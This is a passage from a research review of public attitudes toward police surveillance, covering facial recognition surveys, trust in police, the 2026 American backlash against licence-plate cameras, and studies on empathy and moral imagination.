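Two surveys of American MTurk workers tested the role of political outlook more directly. The first, in October 2019, had 891 usable responses, and the second, in November 2020, had 587. Each recruited roughly equal numbers of Democrats, Republicans and others, because MTurk workers are more liberal than the public. Participants rated the risks and benefits of facial recognition for society, and said how much it worried them and whether they favoured its development and use. The researcher combined these answers into one measure of acceptance.

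The surveys also measured three political outlooks. Right-wing authoritarianism combines obedience to authority with support for harsh punishment and traditional morals. Libertarianism, measured here by statements such as "The government should stop telling people how to live their lives", opposes state interference. Social dominance orientation is a preference for some groups to rank above others. The figures below show how many standard deviations acceptance rises or falls when each factor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same:

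| Factor | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Right-wing authoritarianism | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Libertarianism | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Social dominance orientation | −0.08 | Not significant |
| Scientific knowledge | −0.11 | −0.13 |
| Trust in science | 0.21 | 0.23 |

Authoritarians were more accepting of surveillance and libertarians less accepting, although both outlooks are common on the American right. Education and other demographic characteristics had no consistent effect once the model held these factors constant.

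Political outlook could still be one reason graduates are sometimes warier of surveillance, but its effect is probably small. In the European data, the correlation between education and wanting a strong leader was −0.15. If education and authoritarianism were as weakly related in the United States, a rise of one standard deviation in education would lower acceptance of surveillance by only 0.03 to 0.06 standard deviations through its link with authoritarianism. Differences that small would be hard to detect in an ordinary poll.

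The last two rows suggest another reason why education has such inconsistent effects. People who knew more science were less accepting of facial recognition, while people who trusted science were more accepting. Education tends to go with both, according to research on trust that Maineri and colleagues cite. Someone one standard deviation above average on both knowledge and trust would be only 0.10 standard deviations more accepting than average. The knowledge test was also very general. It had seven true-or-false statements, such as "Electrons are smaller than atoms", so a high score does not show that someone understood how face matching works.

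### When monitoring helps the person monitored

More educated people tend to be more accepting of monitoring when they use it to look after their own health. *A systematic review on patient and public attitudes toward health monitoring technologies* (Chen, Hertog and colleagues, 2025) covers 562 studies of devices such as activity trackers, glucose monitors and smart homes for older people. Sixty-five of them linked acceptance to social and economic characteristics, with women, educated people and high earners generally more receptive. Six found no such link.

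Educated people were more receptive even though they saw the risks. Chen and colleagues also cite research in which women and people with more education were particularly worried about privacy. Someone can worry about privacy and still decide that a heart monitor is worth wearing. The wearer benefits and can usually take the monitor off, whereas a pedestrian scanned by a police van may get no benefit and cannot stop the scan. This difference could explain why education raises acceptance of heart monitors but lowers acceptance of police scanning.

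A simpler explanation is that educated people are more likely to be able to afford the devices. Cost was a major barrier in 72 of the 187 studies that looked at obstacles. The evidence is also patchy, since only 27% of the 562 studies reported participants' education and about a fifth of the quantitative ones used representative samples. A better study would offer everyone the same free monitor and vary whether the data go to the wearer, an insurer or the police.

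Knowing about a device beforehand did not reliably make people more accepting of it. Fifteen studies in the review found no link between the two. This casts doubt on the expectation that resistance to surveillance will fade as people become familiar with it.

### Are the critics uninformed, or the supporters?

In the Home Office's figures, men, Black people, LGB+ people and graduates were all more likely than others to have heard at least a fair amount about police use of facial recognition, and more likely to oppose it. This does not fit the suggestion, sometimes made by supporters, that critics don't understand the technology. But people aged 55 and over had also heard more, and they were more supportive, so awareness evidently does not affect everyone's views in the same way. People who have heard about the technology also may not understand it, and they may have heard quite different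 things.

Few people feel well informed about police facial recognition, even among those who support it. Ritchie and Gray, in *Facial recognition technology used by police is now very accurate*, report a January 2026 survey of 1,001 people in England and Wales. Almost 80% were comfortable with the police using the technology to search for people on watchlists, but only about 10% felt confident that they knew a lot about how and when it is used. Most supporters must therefore have lacked that confidence, as must at least half of the people who were not comfortable, since they made up just over 20% of the sample.

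Comfort levels were almost the same in 2020, when some focus group participants thought the technology existed only in films. Over the same period, the share of people who trusted the police to use it responsibly fell from 63% to about 55%. The 2020 sample covered the whole UK, so the comparison is not exact, but greater familiarity does not seem to have made people more comfortable.

Maineri and colleagues argue the opposite, that supporters lack knowledge. In their view, less educated people may not fully recognise the risks to their privacy, so their acceptance is not a willing exchange of privacy for security. That is plausible for online monitoring, but it is a weak explanation for support of street cameras. Education made almost no difference there, and even the least and most knowledgeable people differed by only 0.14 points on the four-point scale.

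Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found that people who know less about AI are typically more receptive to it because it seems magical to them, not because they think it more capable or more ethical than other people do. The research concerned consumers and AI in general, and the effect depended on AI doing things that seem to require human qualities. It may not apply to surveillance, since a police watchlist may inspire less awe than a poem written by a machine. Even if it applies, a tendency among people who know little about AI doesn't show whether a particular supporter of surveillance has good reasons.

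### What teaching facts can change

Information can change opinions of facial recognition, at least briefly. In February 2021, a third study of American MTurk workers randomly divided 496 people into two groups. Both read a neutral description of the technology. One group also read about research showing that it made more errors with members of racial minorities and could harm marginalised groups. These are the average answers, with higher numbers meaning more agreement or acceptance:

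| Measure | Description only | With message about bias | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| The technology increases inequality (1 to 7) | 4.42 | 4.95 | 0.38 |
| Overall acceptance (1 to 5) | 2.94 | 2.49 | 0.43 |
| Acceptance of five specific uses (1 to 5) | 2.72 | 2.49 | 0.24 |

The message reduced acceptance, but its effect on specific uses, such as police looking for threats in public places, was about half as large as its effect on general opinion. People who favoured inequality between groups did not react significantly differently from others, although the researcher had expected the message to influence them less. Neither did authoritarians or libertarians. However, with about 250 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Participants answered straight after reading, so the experiment did not test whether the effect lasted.

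Ritchie and Gray report that the leading facial recognition systems now have false positive rates below 0.5% for every ethnic group, though the rates remain slightly higher for non-white faces. Someone who learned about bias in 2019 and has not looked since may be badly informed about the systems British police now use. The new figures should make that person more accepting if bias was their only objection, but greater accuracy may worry them more if they object to the police being able to follow people through a city.

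Some facts can also strengthen both sides of an argument. In two standard tests, people comparing pairs of faces made mistakes up to a third of the time. This makes the software look better by comparison, but also makes an officer's check of each match look like a weaker safeguard. People who learn the error rates still have to decide how many innocent people it is acceptable to stop for each suspect caught.

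Özkan and Rabb describe a university course on surveillance technology in *Critical, Motivated, Hopeful* (2024). Students read about the history of surveillance, including American laws that forced enslaved people to carry lights at night, and learned to ask whose safety a "public safety" system protects. They met a city councillor, a union organiser and an employee of a civil liberties group, then analysed a technology of their choice. Özkan and Rabb concluded from students' reflective writing that the course was highly motivating.

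Such writing cannot show how much the course changed students' opinions of surveillance. They may have been critical before they enrolled, or may have written what they thought their teachers wanted. The course also presented resistance to surveillance as ethical action, so any change might come from its values as much as its information. Teachers could separate these effects by surveying students before the course and several months after it, along with similar students taking another subject. The survey would ask about one accurate surveillance system and one faulty one. Students who had mainly learned to judge evidence should become warier of only the faulty system, while those whose values had changed might become warier of both.

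## Do trust, politics and experience of the police explain the differences?

In England and Wales, opinion on facial recognition varies far more with trust in the police than with age, gender or education. Lower trust in the police might therefore be the main reason young people, graduates and Black people are warier of the technology. The published figures suggest that trust explains part of these differences, but probably not most of the gap between young and old.

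### What people who distrust the police think

The Home Office asked respondents how much they trusted the police and whether they supported police use of facial recognition:

| Trust in the police | Respondents | Support police use |
|---|---|---|
| Completely | 298 | 81% |
| Somewhat | 2,386 | 72% |
| Not very much | 900 | 46% |
| Not at all | 306 | 30% |

Even among people with no trust at all, only 39% opposed the technology, while about 30% supported it and the rest took neither side or did not know. The no-trust group is small enough that the nine-point gap could be due to chance.

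Some reasons for distrusting the police are compatible with supporting facial recognition. Someone who thinks officers are bad at catching burglars may want them to have better tools, and someone who thinks officers are prejudiced may prefer to have software pick out suspects. These motives are guesses, but 32% of all respondents chose greater accuracy or reliability than police officers as a benefit of the technology.

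People can also expect good and harm from the same system. In the Home Office survey, 75% said that facial recognition makes it easier to catch criminals and 68% worried about misuse or hacking, so at least 43% held both views. Mesch and Lam (2025), in *Public perceptions about the police's use of facial recognition technologies*, found a similar mix of expectations when they reanalysed a Pew survey of 5,307 US residents. Privacy concerns and familiarity with the technology were important in explaining both the benefits and the harms that people expected. People who expect a benefit may still not approve of the technology. Two people may both expect the police to find more missing children and to track more innocent people, but disagree about whether the benefit justifies the harm.

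### How much of the gap could trust explain?

Among people who trusted the police completely or somewhat, about 73% supported facial recognition, compared with 42% of those who trusted them little or not at all. In the Ipsos poll, people aged 55 to 75 were 11 points more supportive than those aged 18 to 34. Even if trust caused the whole 31-point difference, older people would have to be about 35 points more likely to trust the police for trust to produce that age gap (0.35 × 31 = 11). When Pew asked Americans whether they trusted the police to use facial recognition responsibly, the oldest and youngest differed by only half that much.

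Trust could explain smaller gaps more easily. Support for using live facial recognition to identify serious criminals was five points below average among Black Londoners. If they were about 16 points less likely than the average Londoner to trust the police, that difference in trust alone would explain the gap.

These calculations may exaggerate the effect of trust, because a correlation does not show that trust causes support. Trusting the police may lead people to support their cameras. But someone who already likes the technology may trust the police more for using it, and someone the police have wrongly stopped may turn against both them and the cameras. Some people also give favourable answers about almost anything.

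Changes over time reveal little about whether trust explains the differences in support. In London, trust in the Metropolitan Police fell by four points in a year, while support for using live facial recognition against violent criminals fell by seven. Even if trust had the full 31-point effect, a four-point fall would have reduced support by only about one point, so most of the decline must have another cause. In the surveys that Ritchie and Gray compared, trust in the police to use the technology responsibly fell by about eight points, but people remained just as comfortable with its use. The expected fall in comfort was only two or three points, which the surveys could easily have missed.

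An experiment would be more informative. Researchers could describe the same van to everyone, but first tell a randomly chosen half that inspectors had found serious misconduct in the force running it. That half would have less reason to trust the operator while judging the same technology.

### Authoritarianism, fear of crime and private surveillance

Trust in the police may be part of a wider outlook on crime and authority. In *Understanding Attitudes Toward Police Surveillance*, Conrey and Haney (2024) asked 131 psychology students and 299 Americans on a paid research website to rate ten police practices, including facial recognition, camera drones and taking DNA from people under arrest. They also measured legal authoritarianism, on which people score highly if they trust the police and courts, think the system treats criminals fairly or too leniently, and care less about the rights of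 the accused.

The results below are in standard deviations, like those of the earlier MTurk surveys, with the other factors held constant:

| Factor | Students | Online sample |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authoritarianism | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Acceptance of private surveillance | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| Right-wing authoritarianism | Not significant | Not significant |
| Fear of crime | Not significant | Not significant |
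| Age, gender, ethnicity, education and political leaning | Not significant | Not significant |

The legal authoritarianism scale includes questions about trust in the police and courts, so the study cannot show whether trust matters more than support for tough punishment. The scale's focus on the law may also explain why right-wing authoritarianism made no difference in this study, although it predicted acceptance in the earlier surveys of MTurk workers. Conrey and Haney's measure of right-wing authoritarianism included questions about premarital sex and other matters that have little to do with policing.

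The result for private surveillance is harder to explain by trust in the police. People who accepted employers reading work e-mail or shops tracking purchases also tended to accept police surveillance, even though the police do neither of these things. Perhaps some people are relaxed about being watched by anyone. Conrey and Haney also suggest that everyday monitoring by companies makes police monitoring seem normal. Because they measured everything at the same time, they could not tell these explanations apart.

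Fear of crime mattered little. Among the students, it predicted acceptance only when the model left out demographic characteristics. Women and students who were not White were more afraid of crime, which made it hard to separate the effect of fear from the effects of gender and ethnicity. In the online sample, fear made no clear difference.

Adding all five demographic characteristics to the online model raised the share of variation it explained from 44.5% to only about 46%. People with the same outlook on the law therefore had similar views of police surveillance, whatever their age, gender or education. But as with the four-country survey, that outlook could still be more common in some groups than in others.

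### Ethnicity and the experience of being policed

People who expect the police to single them out have reasons to object to cameras that others may not share. Conrey and Haney cite research linking concern about being a target of police surveillance with psychological distress and with avoiding medical, financial and educational institutions that might involve surveillance. This fits the Home Office's finding that members of ethnic minorities were more likely than White people to say they might avoid an area with live facial recognition, and asking people only whether they support the technology would not measure such distress or avoidance.

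A person's risk of a false match depends on how often the software makes mistakes with faces like theirs and how often they walk past the cameras. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the software wrongly flags one in 10,000 White passers-by and two in 10,000 Black passers-by, and that Black residents pass the vans twice as often because of where the police park them. A Black resident would then be four times as likely as a White resident to be wrongly flagged. Ritchie and Gray's figures suggest that the leading systems' error rates now differ only slightly between groups, but better software would not change where the police park the vans. A Black resident who trusts the police could therefore still have more reason than a White resident to oppose the vans.

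However, only 20% of the Home Office's respondents chose bias as a concern. Many more worried about false identification (49%) or a lack of control over what data the police can collect (46%).

Ethnicity made no difference in Conrey and Haney's regression, which may seem odd if experience of policing matters. Among people with otherwise similar answers, they estimated a gap of 0.01 points on a five-point scale between White respondents and everyone else, with a margin of error of less than 0.2 points. But the study, like the four-country survey, combined minorities whose views may differ. In the Home Office survey, for example, Asian people were more likely than others to have never heard of police facial recognition, whereas Black people tended to have heard more about it. Conrey and Haney's study also included few Black people, with only 41 in the online sample and five among the students.

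The regression also leaves out any effect of ethnicity through people's views of the law. Each extra point of legal authoritarianism was associated with 0.62 points more acceptance. If bad experiences with officers had lowered Black respondents' authoritarianism scores by half a point, the regression would leave out a fall of about 0.3 points in their acceptance. Fear of crime may work in the opposite direction, since some students who were not White may have wanted more police protection while also expecting worse treatment from officers.

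### The American backlash against number-plate cameras

In 2026 American opinion turned against police cameras that read number plates, after reports that officers had misused them. Like biometric surveillance, these cameras record people who are not suspected of anything, though they read plates rather than bodily features. The episode can help show how attitudes respond when an operator's reputation suffers.

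License plate cameras photograph every plate that passes. When linked, they can reconstruct a vehicle's movements over days or weeks, according to *What We Know* (Seets, 2026). The leading supplier, Flock Safety, says it has over 120,000 cameras across the country. *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (Axios, 2026) reported that in August three Arizona cities were looking into how their officers had used the cameras, and that one officer was suspected of using them to track down his wife. At least three officers were arrested and a fourth lost his job after a USA Today investigation, according to TechRadar's *Trump backs Flock license plate cameras*.

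In July, the Republican polling firm Cygnal (2026) found majority support for plate readers. By late August, a YouGov survey of 20,000 people had found more opponents than supporters, according to Slashdot's *As Backlash Grows, More Americans Now Oppose Automated Police License Plate Readers* (2026). Two polls published in September found majority opposition, one from the National Policing Institute, a research organisation, and the other, *What the Flock?* (2026), from the progressive polling group Navigator Research.

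| Poll | Sample | Subject of the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cygnal, July | US voters | Automatic plate readers | 56% | Not reported |
| YouGov, August (Slashdot) | 20,000 people | Flock's cameras in their community; the report omits the exact wording | 38% | 46% |
| National Policing Institute, September | 1,435 adults | Police use of plate readers in their community | 35% | 54% |
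| Navigator Research, September | 1,000 registered voters, plus extra interviews with minorities | Police departments' use of Flock cameras | About 30% | About 53% |

The National Policing Institute found almost the same level of opposition as Navigator Research, so Navigator's political leaning probably did not produce its result. The Flock name, by then familiar from bad news, does not seem to have mattered much either, because the institute asked about plate readers in general. Some people who opposed the cameras did not want them removed. Police1 reported that nearly 60% of the institute's respondents would keep existing programmes, and CivicScience found that 43% of people with an opinion supported cancelling contracts over privacy concerns.

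Different wording could still account for some of the apparent fall since July. Conrey and Haney surveyed an online sample in 2022, four years before the scandal, and plate readers scored 2.95 out of 5, slightly below neutral and below facial recognition, at 3.24. They had told respondents that the devices "automatically scan and collect information about all passing cars".

The YouGov survey is better evidence of a real change, because a majority of its respondents had been in favour the year before, so support must have fallen by at least 12 points. Misuse by individual officers may not have been the only cause. The Institute for Justice (2026), a libertarian law firm, now tracks local governments that have ended their contracts since the start of 2025, so some of the resistance may be older than the August reports. The purpose of the cameras was also controversial. When YouGov (2025) asked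 8,832 adults about local governments sharing plate data with federal agencies "for the purpose of immigration enforcement", neither supporters nor opponents had a majority. The result was almost the same for a question about immigration officers using the data to track undocumented immigrants.

A general loss of trust in the police is unlikely to explain the whole change. If trust mattered as much as it appears to in England and Wales, it would have had to fall by nearly 40 points in a year to reduce support by 12. Perhaps people lost confidence specifically in how officers handle plate data, or learned from the news how much the cameras record. When Navigator Research asked respondents to choose their three main concerns from a list of eight, about a third chose the collection of information about innocent people, the lack of consent, or the government's ability to track where people go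 every day. Fewer than a quarter chose stalking. The reports of misuse may have drawn attention to the cameras, but many people's objections would apply even if every officer followed the rules.

The backlash also crossed party lines. In July, 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats supported plate readers. In September, 55% of Republicans, 66% of Democrats and 70% of independents told Navigator Research they were concerned about Flock cameras. "MAGA Republicans" were the only group in which supporters outnumbered opponents, by 46% to 40%. Politicians were also divided. President Trump backed the cameras, while Florida's Republican governor blocked plate readers on state roads, according to NPR's *Flock cameras draw opposition from across the political spectrum* (2026). The Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed tighter regulation, and the left-wing politicians Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and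 Bernie Sanders proposed a ban.

Party is a poor predictor of views on surveillance, partly because the American right includes both authoritarians and libertarians. In Conrey and Haney's online sample, conservatives were slightly less accepting of it than liberals with the same level of legal authoritarianism, though the difference could be due to chance.

Differences by age and gender resembled those in surveys about facial recognition. Among people aged 18 to 34, 57% opposed police use of Flock cameras, compared with 50% of those aged 55 and over. Men were more likely than women to be concerned (67% compared with 56%), but women were twice as likely to say they did not know enough to answer. Among people who gave an opinion, the gap shrank from 11 points to about six. Women were about as likely as men to list stalking among their main concerns (24% compared with 23%), despite weeks of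 news about officers tracking wives and former partners.

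## What is moral imagination, and does it change judgments about surveillance?

Moral imagination could help to explain why people who know the same things about surveillance judge it differently. Some drivers who read that American officers had used number-plate cameras to track their own wives may have imagined being one of the wives, or being any driver whose movements a stranger could look up. Others may have thought only that the officers deserved to lose their jobs. The most direct evidence is American research on government monitoring of private communications, in which empathy for other groups mattered more than knowledge. Nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether imagining other people's situations changes opinions of police facial recognition.

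### From rehearsing a decision to designing a camera

The American philosopher John Dewey described deliberation as a dramatic rehearsal. Before acting, people try out competing courses of action in their imagination, which lets them discover a mistake without suffering its consequences. A police chief deciding where to park a facial recognition van might imagine it arriving near a school, the software wrongly flagging a 15-year-old boy, and officers questioning him for ten minutes while his friends film it. The chief may then notice an objection that was not on any list of benefits and drawbacks.

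The philosopher Mark Johnson gives imagination a larger role. *Imaginative Value Sensitive Design* (Umbrello, 2018) explains his view that people understand moral concepts through typical examples, not definitions. For instance, they learn what love is from affection and closeness, then use metaphor to extend the concept to less typical cases.

Police searches can illustrate the theory. A typical search involves a house or a pocket, and it is unclear whether scanning faces in a crowd from a police van counts as one. Two people could agree on every fact about how the van works and still disagree about its use. Someone who compares it to a constable with an excellent memory for wanted faces will find little to object to, while someone who compares it to making the whole street stand in an identity parade will find a lot.

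Umbrello concludes that theories that reduce morality to rules, such as utilitarianism, are poor guides for designers, because rules work for typical cases and new technologies are seldom typical. The psychology does not fully support this conclusion, because how people form concepts does not settle which actions are right. Someone who prefers the identity parade comparison still needs a reason to think it is better, and that reason might be a rule against searching people without suspicion.

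The business ethicist Patricia Werhane was more concerned with what people fail to notice. Managers can do harm while following their own standards, because their habitual way of seeing a situation leaves something out. Keeling, Lange and colleagues (2024) at Google drew on her work for a training exercise. In *Moral Imagination for Engineering Teams*, they ask people both to notice the limits of their own perspective and to imagine others. Both matter, because someone can imagine another position without noticing the limits of their own. For example, a police officer might picture being stopped by mistake but assume that every innocent person would stay as relaxed as an officer would.

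Technology designers have also taken up the idea of moral imagination. Batya Friedman, whose team put the camera above the Seattle plaza, wrote a book with David Hendry, subtitled *Shaping Technology with Moral Imagination*, on value sensitive design. This method takes account of human values while designers are still developing a technology. It requires them to consider indirect stakeholders, such as the people crossing the plaza, as well as users. Umbrello accepts that aim but objects that the method treats values such as privacy and autonomy as universal. He thinks imagination should also help designers understand people who live by a different moral tradition.

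### A watchlist camera outside a mosque or a clinic

Imagining someone else's situation can involve several abilities, which researchers do not always distinguish. In *'Intersubjective Empathy' and the desecuritisation of migration*, Skleparis, Karyotis and McNeill (2025) say that inconsistent concepts have held back research on empathy for outgroups (groups a person does not belong to).

Suppose that the police set up live facial recognition opposite a mosque after threats against its worshippers, and opposite a sexual health clinic after assaults in the street. A neighbour who uses neither building could think about the cameras in three ways:

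| Ability | Outside the mosque | Outside the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Taking another's perspective | Worshippers cannot see the watchlist, so they cannot tell whether the police are looking for their attackers or for them. | A patient may want nobody to know about the visit, and cannot check that the police delete the scan. |
| Feeling empathy | The neighbour shares some of the worshippers' unease, or their relief at the protection. | The neighbour shares some of the patient's dread of being recognised. |
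| Foreseeing consequences | The threats may stop, attendance may fall, or a later government may add new names to the list. | The assaults may stop, but some patients may stay away and go without treatment. |

A person can have one of these abilities without the others. A stalker may be very good at working out what someone else knows and expects, but feel no sympathy for them. A sympathetic neighbour may feel afraid on behalf of worshippers who are glad of the camera. A health official could predict missed appointments from attendance records without imagining any particular patient, and might predict them better than the sympathetic neighbour, who sees only the patients who still come. The prediction that patients will miss appointments is plausible, given the research on avoidance that Conrey and Haney cite.

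People may also foresee different consequences depending on who is in power. Scientific American's *Political Affiliation Influences Our Fear of Data Collection* describes research suggesting that Americans' fears of government surveillance change with the governing party and what they think it might do with their data. A supporter of the current government may see no danger in the camera outside the clinic, even though the camera could still be there under a different government.

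An experiment on airport security is closer to the mosque example. In *Group Empathy and Homeland Security*, Sirin, Valentino and Villalobos (2021) showed a national sample of Americans a news story about a possibly threatening incident at an airport, and varied the ethnicity of the people involved. African Americans and Latinos had more empathy for other groups than White respondents did, and were more likely to side with an Arab passenger.

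The same researchers had noticed that members of minorities often felt more at risk from threats such as terrorism than White people did, yet still preferred stronger protection for civil liberties. In *The Social Causes and Political Consequences of Group Empathy*, Sirin, Valentino and Villalobos suggest that they hold this preference because they empathise with other disadvantaged groups, even when their own interests are under threat. Foresight could also explain it. A Black traveller who sees guards single out an Arab passenger may side with that passenger out of sympathy, or because the guards might later single out Black travellers too.

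### Snowden's hope

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for America's National Security Agency, leaked documents about its mass surveillance of communications. He hoped the public would oppose it once they knew about it. In *Testing Snowden's Hypothesis*, Valentino, Neuner and colleagues (2020) examined whether awareness reduces Americans' support for government monitoring of their private electronic communications and web browsing. They suspected that it does not, because most people never imagine that their own privacy is at risk. They also predicted that people who expect the government to watch other groups would oppose surveillance only if they cared about those groups.

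In a nationally representative survey, Valentino and colleagues found that Americans knew more about government surveillance than many observers presume, but that those who knew more were hardly less supportive of it. Personal interests were also largely unrelated to support. Empathy for outgroups strongly predicted opposition, even after the researchers controlled for many other factors. They then ran two experiments, in which outgroup empathy increased opposition but information about actual surveillance practices did not.

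The experiments make the survey's correlation more convincing, but they do not show that information never matters. If Americans already knew a good deal about the surveillance, the experiments may have told them little that was new. Valentino helped develop the group empathy theory that the results support, so a replication by researchers with no stake in the theory would be valuable. People may also judge e-mail monitoring differently from street cameras, as the European data on education showed.

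Information did lower acceptance in the American experiment on racial bias in facial recognition and the Chinese one on repression through social credit systems. Perhaps this was because readers learned who might suffer. People can hardly picture someone misidentified by facial recognition software until they know that it makes such mistakes. A description of how an agency collects e-mails, by contrast, need not mention any victim.

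If that is right, information and empathy work together, and Snowden's revelations may not have given the public a particular person to care about. But in the American experiment, people who favoured inequality between groups reacted to the message about bias much as others did, which counts against this explanation. If the message had worked mainly through sympathy for minorities, it should have affected them less. A better test would show everyone the same error rates and also give a random half an account of one person the police had wrongly stopped.

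### Imagining a friend in prison

*Changing Attitudes and Provoking Action* (2025) tested the effects of imagination more directly, in an experiment on what 1,535 White Americans thought about releasing prisoners during the Covid pandemic. The researcher focused on White people because they tend to be more punitive than other Americans and have less contact with the criminal justice system.

In late 2020 she randomly divided respondents into four groups. One group went straight to the questions about release. The other three first read a short paragraph about the risk of infection in overcrowded prisons, then wrote a few sentences about how it made them feel, how they would feel if they were in prison, or how they would feel if the person they talked to most were in prison.

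Everyone then rated their support for releasing five categories of prisoner, such as the elderly and people awaiting bail, which gave a total score from 0 to 20. They could also write a comment to their county sheriff, which the researcher offered to send.

| Group | Change in support for release | Wrote in favour | Wrote against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went straight to the questions | – | 14% | 22% |
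| Imagined being in prison | +0.84 points | 22% | 16% |
| Imagined a confidant in prison | +1.54 points | 20% | 16% |

The paragraph about infection made no difference by itself, as expected from Valentino and colleagues' results. Imagining a confidant in prison raised support by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a modest change but much larger than the 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations in another recent study of perspective-taking. Imagining oneself in prison had a smaller effect, which chance could explain once the researcher allowed for the number of comparisons she made. By a rough calculation, chance could also explain the 0.7-point gap between the two exercises, so imagining a confidant may not work better than imagining oneself.

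The letters are harder to interpret. People who did either imagination exercise wrote letters more favourable to release than people who went straight to the questions. But neither exercise was clearly more effective than the paragraph about infection. The researcher had also asked both imagination groups what they might try to do about the situation, and that question may have made them more inclined to act, whatever they felt about prisoners.

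Among people who had never been to prison and were not close to anyone who had, imagining a confidant in prison raised support by almost two points. People with either experience were more supportive to begin with, and the exercises did not detectably change their views. Imagination may partly substitute for experience. It might similarly bring someone the police have never stopped closer to the opinions of someone they stop often, though nobody has shown this for police cameras.

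It is also unknown whether the change lasted, and the researcher doubts that a single exercise ever has a lasting effect. She did not register her plans in advance. The pandemic and that summer's protests over racial justice may also have made people unusually receptive.

Other researchers have had less success with short exercises. *Brief empathy interventions online can decrease but not increase empathic tendencies* (2025) reports five studies, the last with 994 Americans split almost evenly between Democrats and Republicans. It repeated an experiment in which one version of the exercise had led people to react as strongly to members of another group as to members of their own. Overall, the online exercises could make people less empathic but not more.

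This is hard to reconcile with the prison experiment, in which nearly 60% of people in the imagination groups expressed concern for prisoners, compared with 14% of those who only read the paragraph. The question may explain some of the difference, because people asked to describe how they would feel with their best friend in prison will naturally mention worrying about a prisoner.

People may feel more empathy without changing their opinions. In *Replication of Changing Hearts and Minds*, Prochazka, Pandey and colleagues (2024) re-analysed an experiment with media messages that portrayed immigrants sympathetically. The messages improved attitudes by increasing empathy, but also worsened them directly. A campaign that asks people to imagine the targets of surveillance could have the same problem if some people resent the attempt to influence them.

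### Workshops and story-writing

Engineers in Google's workshop practise on a fictional technology to get some distance from their own work. A facilitator reads out a story set in 2034, in which a company learns to steer rain clouds towards Dryland, a country in drought. Six weeks later, the rain has washed away topsoil there, and neighbouring Beeland has lost many of its honeybees. Participants play farmers, environmental activists, journalists, the company's engineers and a United Nations spokesperson, and question one another at a mock public hearing. Afterwards, they discuss what mattered to each group and whether they represented it fairly.

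A workshop on live facial recognition could follow the same steps, with participants playing a shopkeeper, a teenager, an officer and someone on the watchlist. Keeling and colleagues describe how to run such an exercise but do not say whether it changes anyone's judgment.

Kathrin Bednar and Sarah Spiekermann use ethical theories instead of characters. They ask people to consider a planned technology's consequences, its effects on people's character and the duties it involves, and to name the values at stake. For the van, people considering consequences might mention arrests and false matches. When considering character, they might ask whether officers who rely on alerts will lose the habit of judging for themselves. The method produces a list of values, and a longer list would show that people had thought of more considerations, but not that they had changed their minds.

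Writing stories leaves participants freer to decide what to imagine. For *Surveillance Imaginaries*, Wilson and Ross (2023) built a website where university staff could write anonymous fiction about monitoring. The site first showed them questions such as who was doing the monitoring, who benefited, and whether people resisted, accepted or embraced it. Few people contributed on their own initiative, so Wilson and Ross also held two online sessions. They collected 33 stories in total.

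In one story, democracy activists at an academic conference fear reprisals from their government. They hack into the recordings and disguise every speaker's face and voice so that nobody can tell who gave which talk. In another, a tutor on an online course suffers years of abuse from an anonymous student. The tutor uses the course's tracking data to identify the student, then names him in front of the class.

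Both authors had answered the same questions, but one imagined escaping from surveillance and the other imagined the satisfaction of using it. The second author had taken the watcher's point of view, like the men in Seattle who objected less to the camera when they were watching its live screen. Thinking hard about surveillance evidently doesn't always lead people to oppose it.

A later project shows how much the results can depend on where people have lived. For *Surveillance imaginaries among Chinese taught postgraduate students studying in the UK*, Wilson (2026) set out to collect stories from such students but decided she first needed to prepare more carefully. Over nine months, she and two colleagues worked with seven informants, five of them Chinese academics or students, to develop suitable questions. They wrote 15 stories in the process.

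In many of the stories, monitoring was a form of care, like a parent's supervision, and being invisible to the university could feel like neglect. But characters also worried about how the university would judge them and guessed at rules that did not exist. Some logged in or uploaded work mainly so the system would record them as diligent. Wilson contrasts this with her earlier research in Western countries, where stories about surveillance centred on freedom and self-determination.

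Fifteen stories by informants and researchers cannot show what Chinese students in general think, but they are consistent with Ariane Ollier-Malaterre's interviews in China, which Wilson summarises. Her interviewees tended to approve of mass surveillance for the common good but were less comfortable with being singled out themselves. A survey question about cameras in general may therefore record the approval but miss the discomfort.

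Neither story-writing project measured whether participants judged surveillance differently afterwards. The stories show what the writers could imagine and perhaps what they feared. To find out whether writing them changed anyone's opinion, researchers would need to ask participants about the same camera before the exercise and some weeks after it, and ask the same questions of people who had written about something else.

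### Whom do people find easy to imagine?

Empathy tends to favour people who are familiar, easy to picture or apparently blameless. Research cited in *Changing Attitudes and Provoking Action* found that people feel more for those they love than for strangers, and less for those they hold responsible for their own misfortune. In the letters to sheriffs, many supporters of release likewise wanted it only for people who were old, ill or convicted of minor offences. The exercises raised support for releasing such groups but had no clear effect on support for releasing everyone.

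Someone thinking about a facial recognition van may picture the police stopping their grandmother by mistake, but give little thought to a man with a criminal record whom the police stop every week.

One reply is that sympathy for a familiar person can spread to strangers. Respondents in the prison experiment thought about one friend and then became more willing to release prisoners they had never met, so familiar people may be a good place to start. However, perspective-taking can fail when people already dislike a group, or when their own group caused its suffering, because it may draw attention to differences instead of similarities. For example, a white supremacist who imagines worshipping at a mosque may not become more sympathetic.

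Vivid scenes can also make rare events seem common. The Metropolitan Police reported about one false alert for every 300,000 faces. At that rate, a commuter who passed a van on 220 days a year for 40 years would have roughly a 3% chance of ever triggering a false alert (8,800 ÷ 300,000). Someone who has just imagined the humiliation of a wrongful stop might guess a much higher figure.

This is a reason to combine imagination with numbers. The 3% is also calculated as if everyone were equally likely to set off a false alert. A commuter who looks like somebody on the watchlist could set one off far more often, and a person who considers only the average is unlikely to think of that commuter.

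### Imagining the victim of a crime

People can also imagine the woman whose attacker the van might catch, which may make them more supportive of surveillance. Imagining a fall, for example, made some older people more willing to have cameras at home. Opponents of prisoner release also thought about people in danger. "The public deserves to be and feel safe," one told the sheriff.

This is a strong objection to the idea that more imagination always leads to more opposition, but not to moral imagination as Werhane and Google's researchers understand it. They want people to consider several positions, including ones that support the technology. That means picturing both the crime victim and the wrongly stopped teenager, even when a campaigner mentions only the teenager or a police force publicises only its arrests.

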